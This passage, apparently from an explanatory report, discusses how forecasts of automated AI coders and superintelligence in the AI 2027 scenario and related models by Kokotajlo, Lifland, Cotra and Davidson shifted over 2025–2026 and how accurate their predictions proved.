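| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
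| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November both expected the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, in 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change in April mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of new coding models. A forecast that moves by two years in eight months can't give a precise estimate of a gap of one or two years. The ranges were also wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

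The dates had moved in the other direction earlier. While the authors were writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, part of the research behind the scenario, gives medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Critics who treat 2027 as the authors' central forecast are therefore not quite right.

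The predictions in *AI 2027* have been fairly accurate. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. With later data they raised this to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on a test of real software repairs were 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

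The gap in the scenario would be longer if everything happened more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. When they allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, the period shifted to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The prediction that matters most for the gap, how much AI would speed up AI research, was the least accurate. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that data centres and test scores accounted for much of the 65%. By November the forecasters thought the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that change reflects real progress, but part reflects the difficulty of measuring the speedup, on which every forecast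 of the gap depends.

Forecasts based on computing power have often underestimated how fast algorithms improve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for human-level AI. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
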